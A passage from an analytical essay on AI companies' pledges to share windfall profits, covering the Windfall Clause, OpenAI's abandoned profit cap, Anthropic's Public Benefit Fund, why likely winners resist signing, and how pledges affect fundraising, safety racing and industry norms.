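These routes would affect a company's pledge differently. A contractor would still have shareholders, and the OpenAI Foundation would still receive its share of any dividends, but the government could keep the AI and most of what it produced. If the government seized a company, American law would normally require it to compensate the shareholders. The foundation would then have money to give away but no claim on later gains. In either case, foreigners could not make the government share unless it had joined a treaty requiring it to.

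The forecasts of individual companies' chances may already include some of this risk, but it is hard to tell how much. If "other" and the two smaller options included an 11% chance of a government winner, less than 8% would remain for China, xAI, Meta and every newcomer. More likely, some forecasters counted a government project under the company at its centre. The worked example would then overstate coverage, because some of the wins it credits to Anthropic and OpenAI would be the government's. Metaculus forecasters also expected a project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes to begin around February 2028, nearly three years before their median date for AGI. They expected either that companies would reach AGI first or that the project would work through companies.

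Secret programmes are harder still to estimate, and the play-money market would not count one, because its question is who will first *reveal* human-level AGI. States can hide money fairly easily. Stanford's AI Index says that private investment figures probably understate China's AI spending, because much of it passes through state funds, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Chips are harder to hide at the scale that frontier AI requires. An American agency would probably have to use the big technology firms' data centres, and a Chinese one would have to draw on China's small share of the world's chip supply. A secret laboratory built from scratch is therefore an unlikely winner while training needs so much hardware. A state that quietly controlled a well-known laboratory seems more plausible. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence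 agency would control a US government-led project if one won.

### Being first and ending up in control

The coverage formula doesn't account for what happens after the moment of success, when somebody else may collect the gains. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, rivals would soon offer something similar and push prices down, so a pledge of the winner's profits might yield little. A widely copied open-weight model might have no single owner to hold to a pledge. Metaculus forecasters seem to expect something like this, since they gave only a 5% chance that one AI company would dominate the economy five years after AGI.

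But a short lead could become decisive if AI took over AI research. If the winner's systems made progress ten times faster and its rivals could not copy them, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at today's speed. How much coming first matters depends on which scenario is closer to the truth, and the forecasts above do not settle that.

Even in the second case, someone could steal the winner's AI by copying the files that hold its trained parameters, and would owe nothing under the winner's pledge. They would still need chips to run it, and a thief with a seventh of the winner's computing power could run only about a seventh as many copies. A government that took over a company's AI after the company succeeded would not face that limit if it also took the data centres.

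A developer may voluntarily give up its position. OpenAI's charter promises to help a safety-minded rival that is close to AGI, and Metaculus forecasters gave an 8% chance that OpenAI would do so by 2031.

Multiplying each signatory's term in the formula by the chance that it keeps control would account for all this. If that chance is 80% for both OpenAI and Anthropic, coverage under the more generous standard falls from 48% to about 38%. A signatory could also overtake an uncommitted winner, which would raise the figure. Nobody has good estimates of how likely either possibility is.

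### A range

An upper estimate of the coverage from existing promises uses the June forecast unchanged, which gives the three leading companies, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, a combined 81% chance of winning. A lower estimate gives China a 27% chance, as in the toy calculation with a three-month lag, and everyone else 8%, which leaves the three companies with 65%. It also assumes a 34% probability, the workshop's figure, that a government project displaces each of them. The lower estimate is roughly half the upper one.

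| What counts as binding | Chance of an uncommitted winner |
|---|---|
| A contract or treaty that gives an outside body a claim | 100% |
| The above, or shares that a charity already owns | 78% to 89% |
| The above, or shares in a company's own subsidiary | 52% to 75% |

The middle row seems the most defensible, because Anthropic can probably still take back the shares in its fund. On that reading, the chance that the winner owes nothing is between 80% and 90%.

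This range assumes that the forecasters are roughly right about how the three companies compare, that a government is equally likely to displace any of them, and that nobody makes a new binding promise before the race ends. It leaves out the possibility of theft, or of a rival overtaking the winner after the race. Changing the legal form of one existing promise could affect the range more than correcting for any of these assumptions or omissions. If Anthropic gave its fund's shares to an independent body that it could not overrule, the range would fall to between 52% and 75%, with no change in any company's chance of winning.

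## Why promising is cheapest for those unlikely to win

The companies whose signatures would add most to coverage may also have the strongest reason to withhold them, because a sharing pledge costs a company little unless that company wins. A laboratory with almost no chance of winning can promise half its future profits and expect never to pay, while the favourite has to treat the same promise as money it may well owe.

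### The selection argument

The argument that long shots will sign and front-runners will not has four premises:

1. The expected cost of a pledge is the firm's chance of winning multiplied by its liability, meaning the sum it would owe if it won.
2. The benefit of signing (goodwill, easier recruitment, friendlier politicians) starts at once.
3. That benefit is about as large for a long shot as for a front-runner.
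4. A firm signs only if the benefit exceeds the expected cost.

A firm therefore signs only if its chance of winning is smaller than the benefit of signing divided by what it would owe if it won. If signing is worth $1 billion and the winner would owe $20 billion, both in today's money, the cut-off is 5%. The table applies this cut-off to an invented industry of thirteen firms.

| Firm | Chance of winning | Expected cost of signing | Signs? |
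|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | $7 billion | No |
| B | 25% | $5 billion | No |
| C | 15% | $3 billion | No |
| Ten others | 2.5% each | $0.5 billion each | Yes |

Ten of the thirteen firms sign, but coverage is only 25%, so the winner would probably owe nothing. A newspaper could still truthfully report that three quarters of the industry had promised to share.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. They expect a firm to be less willing to sign the Windfall Clause as its chance of a windfall in the near future rises, because directors answer to shareholders. A signature would then be mild evidence that the firm does not expect to win. In their illustration, the liability is worth about $65 billion in present money, so a benefit of $1 billion would attract only firms with less than about a 1.5% chance of a windfall, which is a lower cut-off than 5%.

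### What an uncommitted winner might lose anyway

The designers of the clause reply that a winner that had not signed would be unlikely to keep all its gains. If AI put millions out of work and made one company immensely rich, governments would face strong pressure to tax the company or seize its assets, which might cost it more than the clause would. The true cost of signing is therefore what a signatory would lose minus what an uncommitted winner would lose. If firm C expected to lose $15 billion to special taxes that a signatory would escape, signing would add only $5 billion to its liability. The cut-off would rise to 20%, firm C would sign, and coverage would reach 40%.

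This works only if signing protects a firm from tax. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that people who expect a share will oppose heavy taxes on signatories, but they acknowledge that a private contract cannot stop a state from taxing. They tentatively suggest that a suitable tax should replace payments under the clause, and that an independent body should decide which taxes qualify. A well-designed global tax would qualify but a poorly designed national one would not, so a signatory could owe both the national tax and its payments under the clause.

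A front-runner may also expect to defeat the tax. The report on the clause predicts that the winner will face a public backlash but have enormous resources for lobbying, and it leaves open, in a footnote, which side would prevail. The more powerful a company expects to become, the less the threat of taxation should worry it, so this reply is least persuasive to the firms whose signatures matter most.

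They also point out that the benefits of signing begin immediately while the payments may be decades away, so the benefits would be worth more even if the two sums were equal. This gives firms in general a good reason to sign, but it does little to narrow the gap between the leaders and firms that are unlikely to win. The worked example already uses today's money, and a front-runner that expects to win soon has less time before it must pay.

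### Whether long shots gain as much

The weakest premise is probably that everyone gains the same from signing. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. An AI laboratory should not count on a saving that large, but any percentage saving is worth more to a company with a larger payroll. Politicians also tend to threaten the companies that voters have heard of. And a promise is more impressive when it might cost something, so a front-runner should win more credit for signing than a laboratory that is unlikely to earn the profits it promises to share.

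The record since 2020 also counts against the premise. If a developer unlikely to win could gain $1 billion from a promise that cost it half as much, several should have signed the Windfall Clause by now. Yet no major developer, even among those well behind, announced that it had signed in the clause's first five years. This is most likely because an obscure firm gains very little by signing.

If the benefit of signing rose in exact proportion to a firm's chance of winning, the selection effect would disappear, and either every firm would sign or none would. The benefit presumably does rise with the chance of winning, but less than proportionally. In the example, firm A would sign if it valued the goodwill at more than $7 billion, which is a large sum but conceivable for a company worth a trillion dollars.

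### Asking likelier winners for less

Another way to get front-runners to sign is to ask less of them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm with a higher chance of a windfall might take on a smaller obligation, because the same obligation costs it more in expectation. In the example, firm A would accept a liability of up to about $2.9 billion, firm B $4 billion and firm C $6.7 billion. The firms least likely to win would still accept the full $20 billion.

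| Terms | Coverage | Owed if firm A wins | Average sum shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, voluntary | 25% | $0 | $5 billion |
| Scaled to each firm's chance, voluntary | 100% | $2.9 billion | $8 billion |
| $2.9 billion, voluntary | 100% | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
| $20 billion, compulsory | 100% | $20 billion | $20 billion |

Scaling raises coverage from 25% to 100%, but the average sum shared rises only from $5 billion to $8 billion, and the most likely winner owes the least. The effect is larger with the designers' own figures. A firm with an even chance of the 2060 windfall, and $1 billion to gain from signing, could afford to promise about $15 billion a year instead of $488 billion. The $15 billion would be 0.3% of its profits, less than the roughly 1% that a typical Fortune 500 company already gives away.

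Scaling the terms to a firm's chance of winning would also reward delay. A firm that signed today, while unlikely to win, would accept the full liability, but if it waited until it was the most likely winner, it could accept only a seventh of it. Firms would also have reason to exaggerate their chances, and it is not obvious who could check their claims.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise of this kind when its success seemed unlikely. In March 2019, when it had around 100 employees and no products, it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, with any excess going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2020 that a successful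 OpenAI might capture all the future value in the universe, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

At first the cap became stricter as OpenAI advanced. The company had said it expected to offer later investors lower multiples, presumably because they would take less risk. It negotiated the figure with each of them, and by 2021 Altman described the cap as "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. But in 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double in about four years and grow sixfold in ten.

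By the end of 2024 the company wanted to abandon the cap. OpenAI (2024) explained that it had once expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but major companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI. Investors putting in money on that scale wanted ordinary shares. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May, Altman added that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. The October 2025 restructuring gave every investor conventional stock with no limit on returns, as OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out.

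Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* says Altman's reasoning is hard to follow. If competition had made colossal profits unlikely, the caps would never have applied and investors would have had no reason to object. Their reported pressure to remove the caps suggests they still thought such profits possible. This objection is strong where the cap was 100 times the investment, but weaker for later investors, who could have reached a single-digit cap without OpenAI becoming dominant.

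The effect of the change depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. As a simplified example, suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take the first $1 trillion of payouts, and the nonprofit's new 26% stake is never diluted.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
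| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Under the new terms, the nonprofit gets its money sooner and does better if OpenAI is merely very successful. OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), emphasised in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit would have major resources "before AGI arrives". The nonprofit does much worse if OpenAI earns the kind of windfall the cap was designed for, although its warrant for extra shares would recover some of the difference.

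OpenAI therefore gave up the most expensive part of its promise once it had become a plausible winner, as we would expect from the selection argument. But its need for capital grew over the same years, and might have forced the change even if its chances of winning had stayed the same. The promise was also easy to loosen, because OpenAI had said from the start that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

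### Anthropic's pledge from the front

Anthropic is the main counterexample because it committed 5% of its shares in October 2026, when forecasters already ranked it among the most likely winners. Its board can add more as the company's value rises. Scaled obligations would instead shrink as a firm's prospects improved.

However, much of what Anthropic has promised dates from when it was unlikely to win. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the founders' pledges and the employee matching programme both go back to its founding. Together they make up about 15 percentage points of the roughly 20% of its stock that Anthropic counts as dedicated to the public good. The newer 5% may also cost the company less than it seems to, because it can probably still take those shares back.

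If the 5% goes to the public, Anthropic's other shareholders will break even only if the pledge raises the company's value by about 5.3%. That percentage is the same whether a company is leading or behind, so a pledge of shares largely avoids the selection problem as long as the benefit grows with the company. Anthropic's benefit may well have grown in this way. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, noted that the company was preparing a record share sale while public reactions to AI were becoming more hostile. Such a firm has more to gain from a generous announcement than a start-up does, though this does not establish why Anthropic made the pledge.

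### Why the window closes

Agreement is cheap only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose that 25 firms each have a 4% chance, with the same benefit of $1 billion and liability of $20 billion as before. Signing has an expected cost of $0.8 billion for each firm, so they all sign and coverage is 100%. If they wait until one firm has a 60% chance, that firm's expected cost will be $12 billion and it will refuse. The other 24 will sign more readily because their chances have fallen, but coverage will be only 40%. If all 25 had signed a binding contract at the start, the leader would still owe its share.

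The June 2026 forecast gave Alphabet about a 33% chance of winning, so a promise that made it liable for $20 billion if it won would already have an expected cost of $6.6 billion. The leading companies have therefore partly lost the chance to promise cheaply, unless they have much more than $1 billion to gain by promising.

Signing becomes more expensive as the windfall approaches, even for firms whose chances of winning do not change, and O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that "the clock is ticking". The liability in the designers' example was only $65 billion because the payments were four decades away. If the same payments of $488 billion a year began in five years, they would be worth about $2.9 trillion, and a firm with a 1% chance of owing them would face an expected cost of $29 billion.

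Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, are more hopeful about a late agreement. In their model, each firm chooses how much care to take, and taking more care slows it down. The winner's level of care is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would destroy the prize for everyone. A firm with a narrow lead has to cut corners to stay in front, but it can take more care if a sharing pledge has made losing less bad.

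Suppose two firms each consider a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster, and the leader's advantage in ability lets it take only enough care for a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. If winning safely is worth 1 to the leader, its expected payoff is 0.5. If both firms sign a clause that commits the winner to give 62.5% of the prize to causes they value at 60 cents on the dollar, the leader can take full care. Its payoff then rises to 0.75, half from what it keeps and half from the good its donation does. The leader gains by signing even though it knows it will win, which we would not expect from the selection argument.

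Bova and colleagues also find that firms that signed early would usually rather keep the clause than have none, even after learning who leads. The leading firm would still like to weaken a strong clause, much as OpenAI weakened its own promise.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The clause binds no one unless every competitor signs. The firms must also care about the causes that receive the money. If they place no value on those donations, the clause costs the winner money without making any firm more careful. The model also assumes that everyone knows how strong each firm is, but real laboratories keep some of their best AI systems private, and signing might reveal how well they expect to do. Even if all these assumptions hold, a leader gains nothing by joining if it is so far ahead that it can take full care and still win. Joining leaves it worse off if it values donated money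 less than money it keeps.

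## Whether a pledge weakens the developer that makes it

A sharing pledge pays out only if the developer that made it wins, and the pledge might make winning harder. Training advanced AI takes enormous amounts of outside money. An investor choosing between two equally good laboratories would rather own the one that keeps all its gains, so the signatory might raise less, buy fewer chips, fall behind and, at worst, lose to a developer that made no pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues list this among the objections to the Windfall Clause and call it a "valid concern".

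### What investors would take off the price

If 40% of a firm's value comes from the chance that it will earn a windfall, and it pledges to give away 20% of its profits in those outcomes, its valuation falls by 8% (20% of 40%). New investors lose nothing, since they pay 8% less for each share. The people who owned the firm when it signed bear the loss. The firm also has less to spend, because a share sale that would have raised $10 billion now raises $9.2 billion.

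The Windfall Clause would usually cost less than this. Its average rate reaches 20% only when a firm's profits are nearly 11% of world output. If investors had in mind windfalls of around 2% of world output, the clause would take about a tenth of them, and the valuation would fall by about 4%.

The 40% is harder to judge. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed in 2020 that windfalls were so unlikely that they made up very little of a signatory's present value. That is hard to believe of the leading developers now. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). If world output is about $120 trillion, a firm with profits of 1% of it would make $1.2 trillion a year and be worth $24 trillion at 20 times its profits. If investors saw even a 2.5% chance of Anthropic soon becoming such a firm, that chance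 would already account for 40% of its valuation.

A smaller budget hurts a firm more when spending has a stronger effect on who wins. Suppose two otherwise equal firms spend everything they raise, and only one signs the pledge. If a firm's chance of winning is proportional to its spending, the 8% shortfall lowers the signatory's chance from 50% to 47.9%. If the odds are instead proportional to the tenth power of spending, so that small differences matter much more, its chance falls to about 30%. The table shows both cases and the average share of the winner's windfall that would be given away.

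| Pledge | Fall in valuation | Chance of winning, odds proportional to spending | Average share given away | Chance of winning, small differences magnified | Average share given away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 20% of a windfall | 8% | 47.9% | 9.6% | 30.3% | 6.1% |
| 50% of a windfall | 20% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

Even in the worst case, the public can expect more from a pledge than from no pledge. But if small differences decide the race, promising half a windfall yields less on average than promising a fifth, because the larger pledge does more to reduce the signatory's chance of winning. That reduced chance also matters to anyone who wants the signatory to win for other reasons, such as because it is the more careful developer.

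Odds proportional to computing power are probably closer to the truth. A rival with a seventh of the leader's computing power would win 12.5% of the time under that rule and almost never under the other. The toy calculations for China, which has roughly that disadvantage, gave it a chance of between 8% and 27%. This is only a rough check, because Chinese laboratories also gain from copying, though a signatory could copy too. A company such as Alphabet would lose less from a pledge than a start-up would, because it can pay for much of its research from its existing business and so depends less on selling shares.

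### Paying in shares instead of cash

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could pay the distributor in shares, perhaps through stock options or contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares only when a set event happens, in this case a windfall. The firm could then sell new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on windfall profits, so that the pledge would not deter them. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that this might require changing the company's charter. They add that if the clause would unavoidably create perverse incentives, it "may not be a project worth pursuing".

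A former equity analyst replied that the form of payment makes little difference. A company that owes $1 billion can sell new shares to raise the cash, or pay in shares and then buy back the same amount to reverse the dilution. A prior claim does not help much either, because priority matters mainly in a bankruptcy, and a bankrupt company has no windfall to share. A share's value depends on the cash its owner can expect to receive, and the clause sets how much of that cash goes to someone else.

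New investors could avoid the cost if the clause covered only the profits belonging to shares that existed at signing. If a company with 80 shares signs and then sells 10 more, its top rate falls from 50% to 50% × 80/90, or 44.4%. But the company can keep issuing shares. A start-up might sign while three founders own all of it, sell most of the company over several funding rounds, pay its staff in new shares, and end up with a pledge that covers 1% of its stock. Its top rate would then be 0.5%, and it could buy back the last of the original shares and owe nothing.

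The analyst seems right about the total cost. Paying in shares might still help for a while, since technology investors often overlook the dilution from shares given to staff and might overlook this dilution too. But a signatory could not rely on investors making that mistake.

The clause's designers later favoured a version in which the company issues very low-ranking shares when it signs and a trust holds them. These shares could be almost worthless at first and pay out only if the company made enormous profits. The 8% fall in the example would remain, because the trust would take the same cash from the same windfall. But every later investor could see the claim and price it, and the company could not quietly shrink it as long as the terms protected the trust from dilution. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar arrangement, a warrant that depends on a more than tenfold rise in the share price.

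### How sharing can reduce corner-cutting

A pledge could also change how recklessly developers race. Bova and colleagues model the trade-off between care and speed by extending a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. A firm's score is its ability minus its level of care, which runs from 0 to 1, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its win is safe. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. The more "enmity" a firm has towards its rivals, the more it minds losing to them. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's safe win is half as bad as a disaster, so it is worth 0.5 to the loser.

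The leader would like to take full care, but the runner-up might then overtake it. Suppose the leader is 0.25 ahead in ability and chooses a care level of 0.8. The runner-up can win by cutting its own care to just under 0.55, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.55. If it loses, it gets half of 0.8, or 0.4, so it cuts. It stops gaining from a cut only when the leader lowers its care to 0.5, where the runner-up expects 0.25 whether it wins or loses. In general, the most care the leader can take without being overtaken equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrower lead or greater enmity makes disaster more likely.

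Bova and colleagues add a clause that makes the winner donate part of the prize, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. If the winner has to donate everything, winner and loser benefit equally from the good the donations do, so nobody gains by cutting corners and everyone takes full care.

The firms decide whether to join before they know which of them is strongest. They weigh the value of guaranteed donations against a chance at the whole prize in a dangerous race. The table applies the model's formulas with enmity set to 0.5 and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

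| Number of firms | Risk of disaster without a clause | Least a donated dollar must be worth to a firm for it to join |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 58 cents |
| 5 | 45% | 33 cents |
| 10 | 65% | 19 cents |

The more dangerous the race, the less a firm gives up by joining the pledge, so the less it has to value the donations to join. With five firms, each would join even if it valued a donated dollar less than a dollar kept by a rival, which is worth 50 cents to it.

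This result is encouraging, but it does not address the worry about investors. Each firm's ability is fixed in the model, so a firm cannot lose money or chips by signing, and the most able firm always wins. Because the clause binds no one until every competitor has signed, Bova and colleagues do not model a race in which one developer is bound and another is not.

Their payoff rules can still show what would happen. Suppose two firms race, and one signs a binding pledge to donate the whole prize, whatever the other does. Both value each donated dollar at 60 cents, and the other numbers stay the same.

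| Who signs | Signatory's average payoff | Uncommitted firm's average payoff | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | n/a | 0.58 | 77% |
| One firm | 0.47 | 0.70 | 87% |
| Both | 0.60 | n/a | 100% |

A lone signatory makes the race safer. It has less to gain from winning, so it takes fewer safety risks when it is behind, and an uncommitted leader can then be more careful. But the uncommitted firm still keeps the whole prize if it wins, so it gets most of the benefit while the signatory bears the loss. Each firm does better by staying out, whatever its rival does, even though both would rather both sign than neither. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a good reason to include a clause that delays the pledge until everyone has joined.

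### What pledging developers have raised

Anthropic has had no visible trouble raising money, although its founders have promised to give away most of their own shares. In May 2026, long after they made that promise, the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) named investors that seek financial returns, including Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and two of Singapore's state investment companies. Large cloud-computing companies had committed $15 billion of the total earlier.

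Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October. A month later it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares were priced at $83, above the expected range. They closed their first day at just over $97, on a day when American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

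Nobody knows what Anthropic would have raised without its pledges. If investors valued the company 5% lower because it put 5% into the fund, it would have been worth $1.58 trillion without the fund, and the same shares would have raised about $4 billion more. No one could detect an effect of that size. On the first day, the shares opened at $111.50 and lost about 13% by the close. Selling them at the closing price would have raised almost $14 billion more than the offer did, so ordinary misjudgement of demand had a larger effect than the fund could have had.

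Investors may also have expected the pledges to cost them little. The founders' promises cost other shareholders nothing, because the founders are giving away their own stock. The fund could cost those shareholders 5%, and the shares that match employees' donations roughly another 3%, for a total of about 8%, as in the earlier example. But an investor could reasonably guess that some of the fund's shares would never leave the company.

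Before Anthropic's IPO, analysts worried more about who would control the company than about how much it would give away. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that its status as a public benefit corporation "could cause some investors to discount the stock". The research firm PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0, but thought the score could fall to 5.5 or rise to 8.5 once the filing revealed the details. This was the widest range of anything it scored. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School have studied companies that give guardians of their mission the power to override investors. Fortune (2026) counted only three: Anthropic, one that had failed spectacularly, and one that had "already melted down once".

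Investors can more easily price a promise to give away 5% than the chance that a board will one day decide to give away far more. A pledge with fixed terms might therefore worry investors less than an open-ended mission, even if it led the developer to give away more on average.

OpenAI's experience counts against pledges, at least large ones, because investors' demand for ordinary shares helped to end its profit cap in 2025. A cap is much harsher on investors than a gift of 5% of the stock. If 40% of a company's value lay above the cap, its valuation would fall by 40%. The two cases fit the idea that investors accept giving up a small part of a windfall but resist giving up most of it, though two companies are not much evidence.

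Money had also not been Anthropic's main constraint before its offering. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. If every investor had paid 8% less, it would have had about $120 billion left. That may change in the next few years, because Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If it raised $300 billion of that by selling shares, an 8% lower price would cost it $24 billion.

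Anthropic's shares now trade every day, which allows a better test. If its board unexpectedly added 2% to the fund and the share price promptly fell by about 2%, investors would evidently regard the gift as real and see little benefit to the company. Ordinary price movements could easily hide the effect of a single announcement, but several announcements would start to be informative.

### Gains that might make up the loss

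A pledge could make up for its cost by raising the firm's chance of a windfall. In the original example, raising that chance by a quarter, say from 4% to 5%, would offset the entire 8% loss.

If a pledge strengthens a developer, it most likely does so by helping it attract and keep staff. O'Keefe and colleagues take protests by Google and Microsoft employees over controversial uses of AI as a sign that many top researchers prefer a responsible employer. Neil Mehta, whose firm Greenoaks helped lead Anthropic's May funding round, praised the "unmatched clarity of purpose" of Anthropic's researchers, though as an investor he has reason to speak well of the company. Many of those researchers might have joined for Anthropic's work on safety whether or not it promised to share its profits.

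Lower wages alone would not cover the cost of a pledge. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion spends $10 billion a year on pay, and a pledge lets it pay 10% less. Discounted at 10% a year, the $1 billion annual saving is worth $10 billion, compared with a loss of $120 billion. To make up the difference, the pledge would have to attract people good enough to change the outcome of the race. That is possible in a field where a few researchers can matter a great deal, but nobody has measured whether pledges have this effect.

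A pledge is less likely to help a developer with customers. O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies in which companies that spend more on social responsibility also perform better financially, but the cause may run the other way, since profitable companies can afford to spend more. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 although its founders' pledges had not changed. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to the quality of its models compared with those of its rivals. Businesses that pay for AI by the task seem to care mostly about how well it works.

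Political protection could be worth more than either, since a government can take a company's whole windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a firm that has promised to share with the world is a less attractive target for seizure, because nationalising it would anger every other country that expects a payment. That argument applies only to a pledge with foreign beneficiaries, and Anthropic has not yet named any beneficiaries.

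Anthropic's earlier commitments did not prevent a dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors the dispute was a risk. Axios thought the dispute had drawn attention to Anthropic's public-benefit status, and that more attention could make investors warier of the stock. A public mission can therefore bring a developer into conflict with its own government as well as earn it goodwill. Officials would have less to object to if a developer promised only to give away money.

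## Whether pledges change firms that never signed

A pledge could influence a developer that has not made it. If most of its rivals promise to share, the managers of an uncommitted laboratory might come to see sharing as normal for AI companies. This is norm diffusion, the spread of a standard of conduct to actors who never formally accepted it. It would not raise coverage, since nobody could sue such a laboratory for a share, but it would make the coverage gap less harmful. If the chance of an uncommitted winner is 85%, and a norm gave that winner a 20% chance of sharing anyway, the chance of a winner that neither owes nor gives anything would fall to 68%.

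A firm may also do what its rivals do because it had planned to all along, because a law pushed it to, or because it wants some of the publicity.

| Explanation | Would the firm have acted if no rival had pledged? | Would it carry on once the publicity faded? |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | Yes | Yes |
| Response to law | Yes | Yes, while the law lasted |
| Imitation for publicity | No | Probably not |
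| Norm diffusion | No | Yes |

Imitation for publicity is the hardest to tell apart from norm diffusion because the two look identical at first. The difference matters because a company that has just developed transformative AI before its rivals may no longer need good publicity.

### How a norm could reach an outsider

Each new pledge makes the remaining holdouts more conspicuous to customers and politicians. It also gives their employees a precedent to cite. An engineer at Google can ask why the company has nothing like Anthropic's fund, and can leave if the answer is poor. Investors mostly oppose giving money away, but they like to know the terms in advance. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that Anthropic's announcement helped potential investors "know what they're buying". If buyers came to expect such a statement,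 a company preparing to sell shares might have to declare how much it would give away, even if the amount was zero.

Firms also copy each other when they don't know what works, as the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safety measures to how dangerous its models became. OpenAI published a similar policy that December and Google DeepMind the following May, though neither had agreed to follow Anthropic. Copying is probably only part of the explanation, because the British government had asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

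Legislators can then require all firms to do what some volunteered to do. California did this in September 2025 with SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Legislation is the most reliable way to change the behavior of a firm that never signed, although the firm is then responding to the law rather than to the pledge.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how norms spread among states. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Progress is slow until about a third of states have accepted the norm. Many others then join quickly, in a "cascade", because their leaders want to look legitimate, fit in and be well thought of. Eventually people take the norm for granted, as they now do women's right to vote. In the campaign against anti-personnel landmines, about 60 states,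 roughly a third of the total, supported a ban by May 1997. More than 120 signed the treaty that December.

Finnemore and Sikkink add that the early supporters must include some "critical" states, without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. The United States has used almost no antipersonnel mines since 1991, though its restraint began before the treaty. Russia has laid them across Ukraine since 2022. A sharing norm could fail in the same way if every laboratory accepted it except the first to reach advanced AI.

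Finnemore and Sikkink drew the one-third rule from a world of nearly 200 states, and there is no good reason to expect it to hold for the six leading American AI developers. If Anthropic and OpenAI count as having accepted a sharing norm, they already make up a third of the six, but the rule doesn't give us good reason to expect the other four (Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) to follow.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) explains in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* why the tipping point can be so hard to predict. Suppose ten laboratories differ only in how many others must share before they will. The first needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. The first laboratory shares, which brings in the second, then the third, until all ten are sharing. If the second laboratory needed two others instead of one, the first would share and nobody would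 follow, even though the other nine laboratories were unchanged.

### Evidence from older voluntary schemes

Researchers have studied voluntary schemes in other industries for decades, mostly to find out whether members kept their promises. The American chemical industry's scheme, Responsible Care, followed the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve their safety and environmental records, but in the early years nobody outside the firms checked their progress, and the trade association did not expel those that failed. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the toxic-release figures that federal law had begun to require to follow some 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Pollution fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms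 that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for that selection in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. They looked at 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Over the same period, pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year.

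So the non-members changed, and faster than the members. Responsible Care is an unlikely cause, because the reporting law applied to both groups and let local newspapers name the worst polluters in town. This looks like a response to law, in the terms of the table above.

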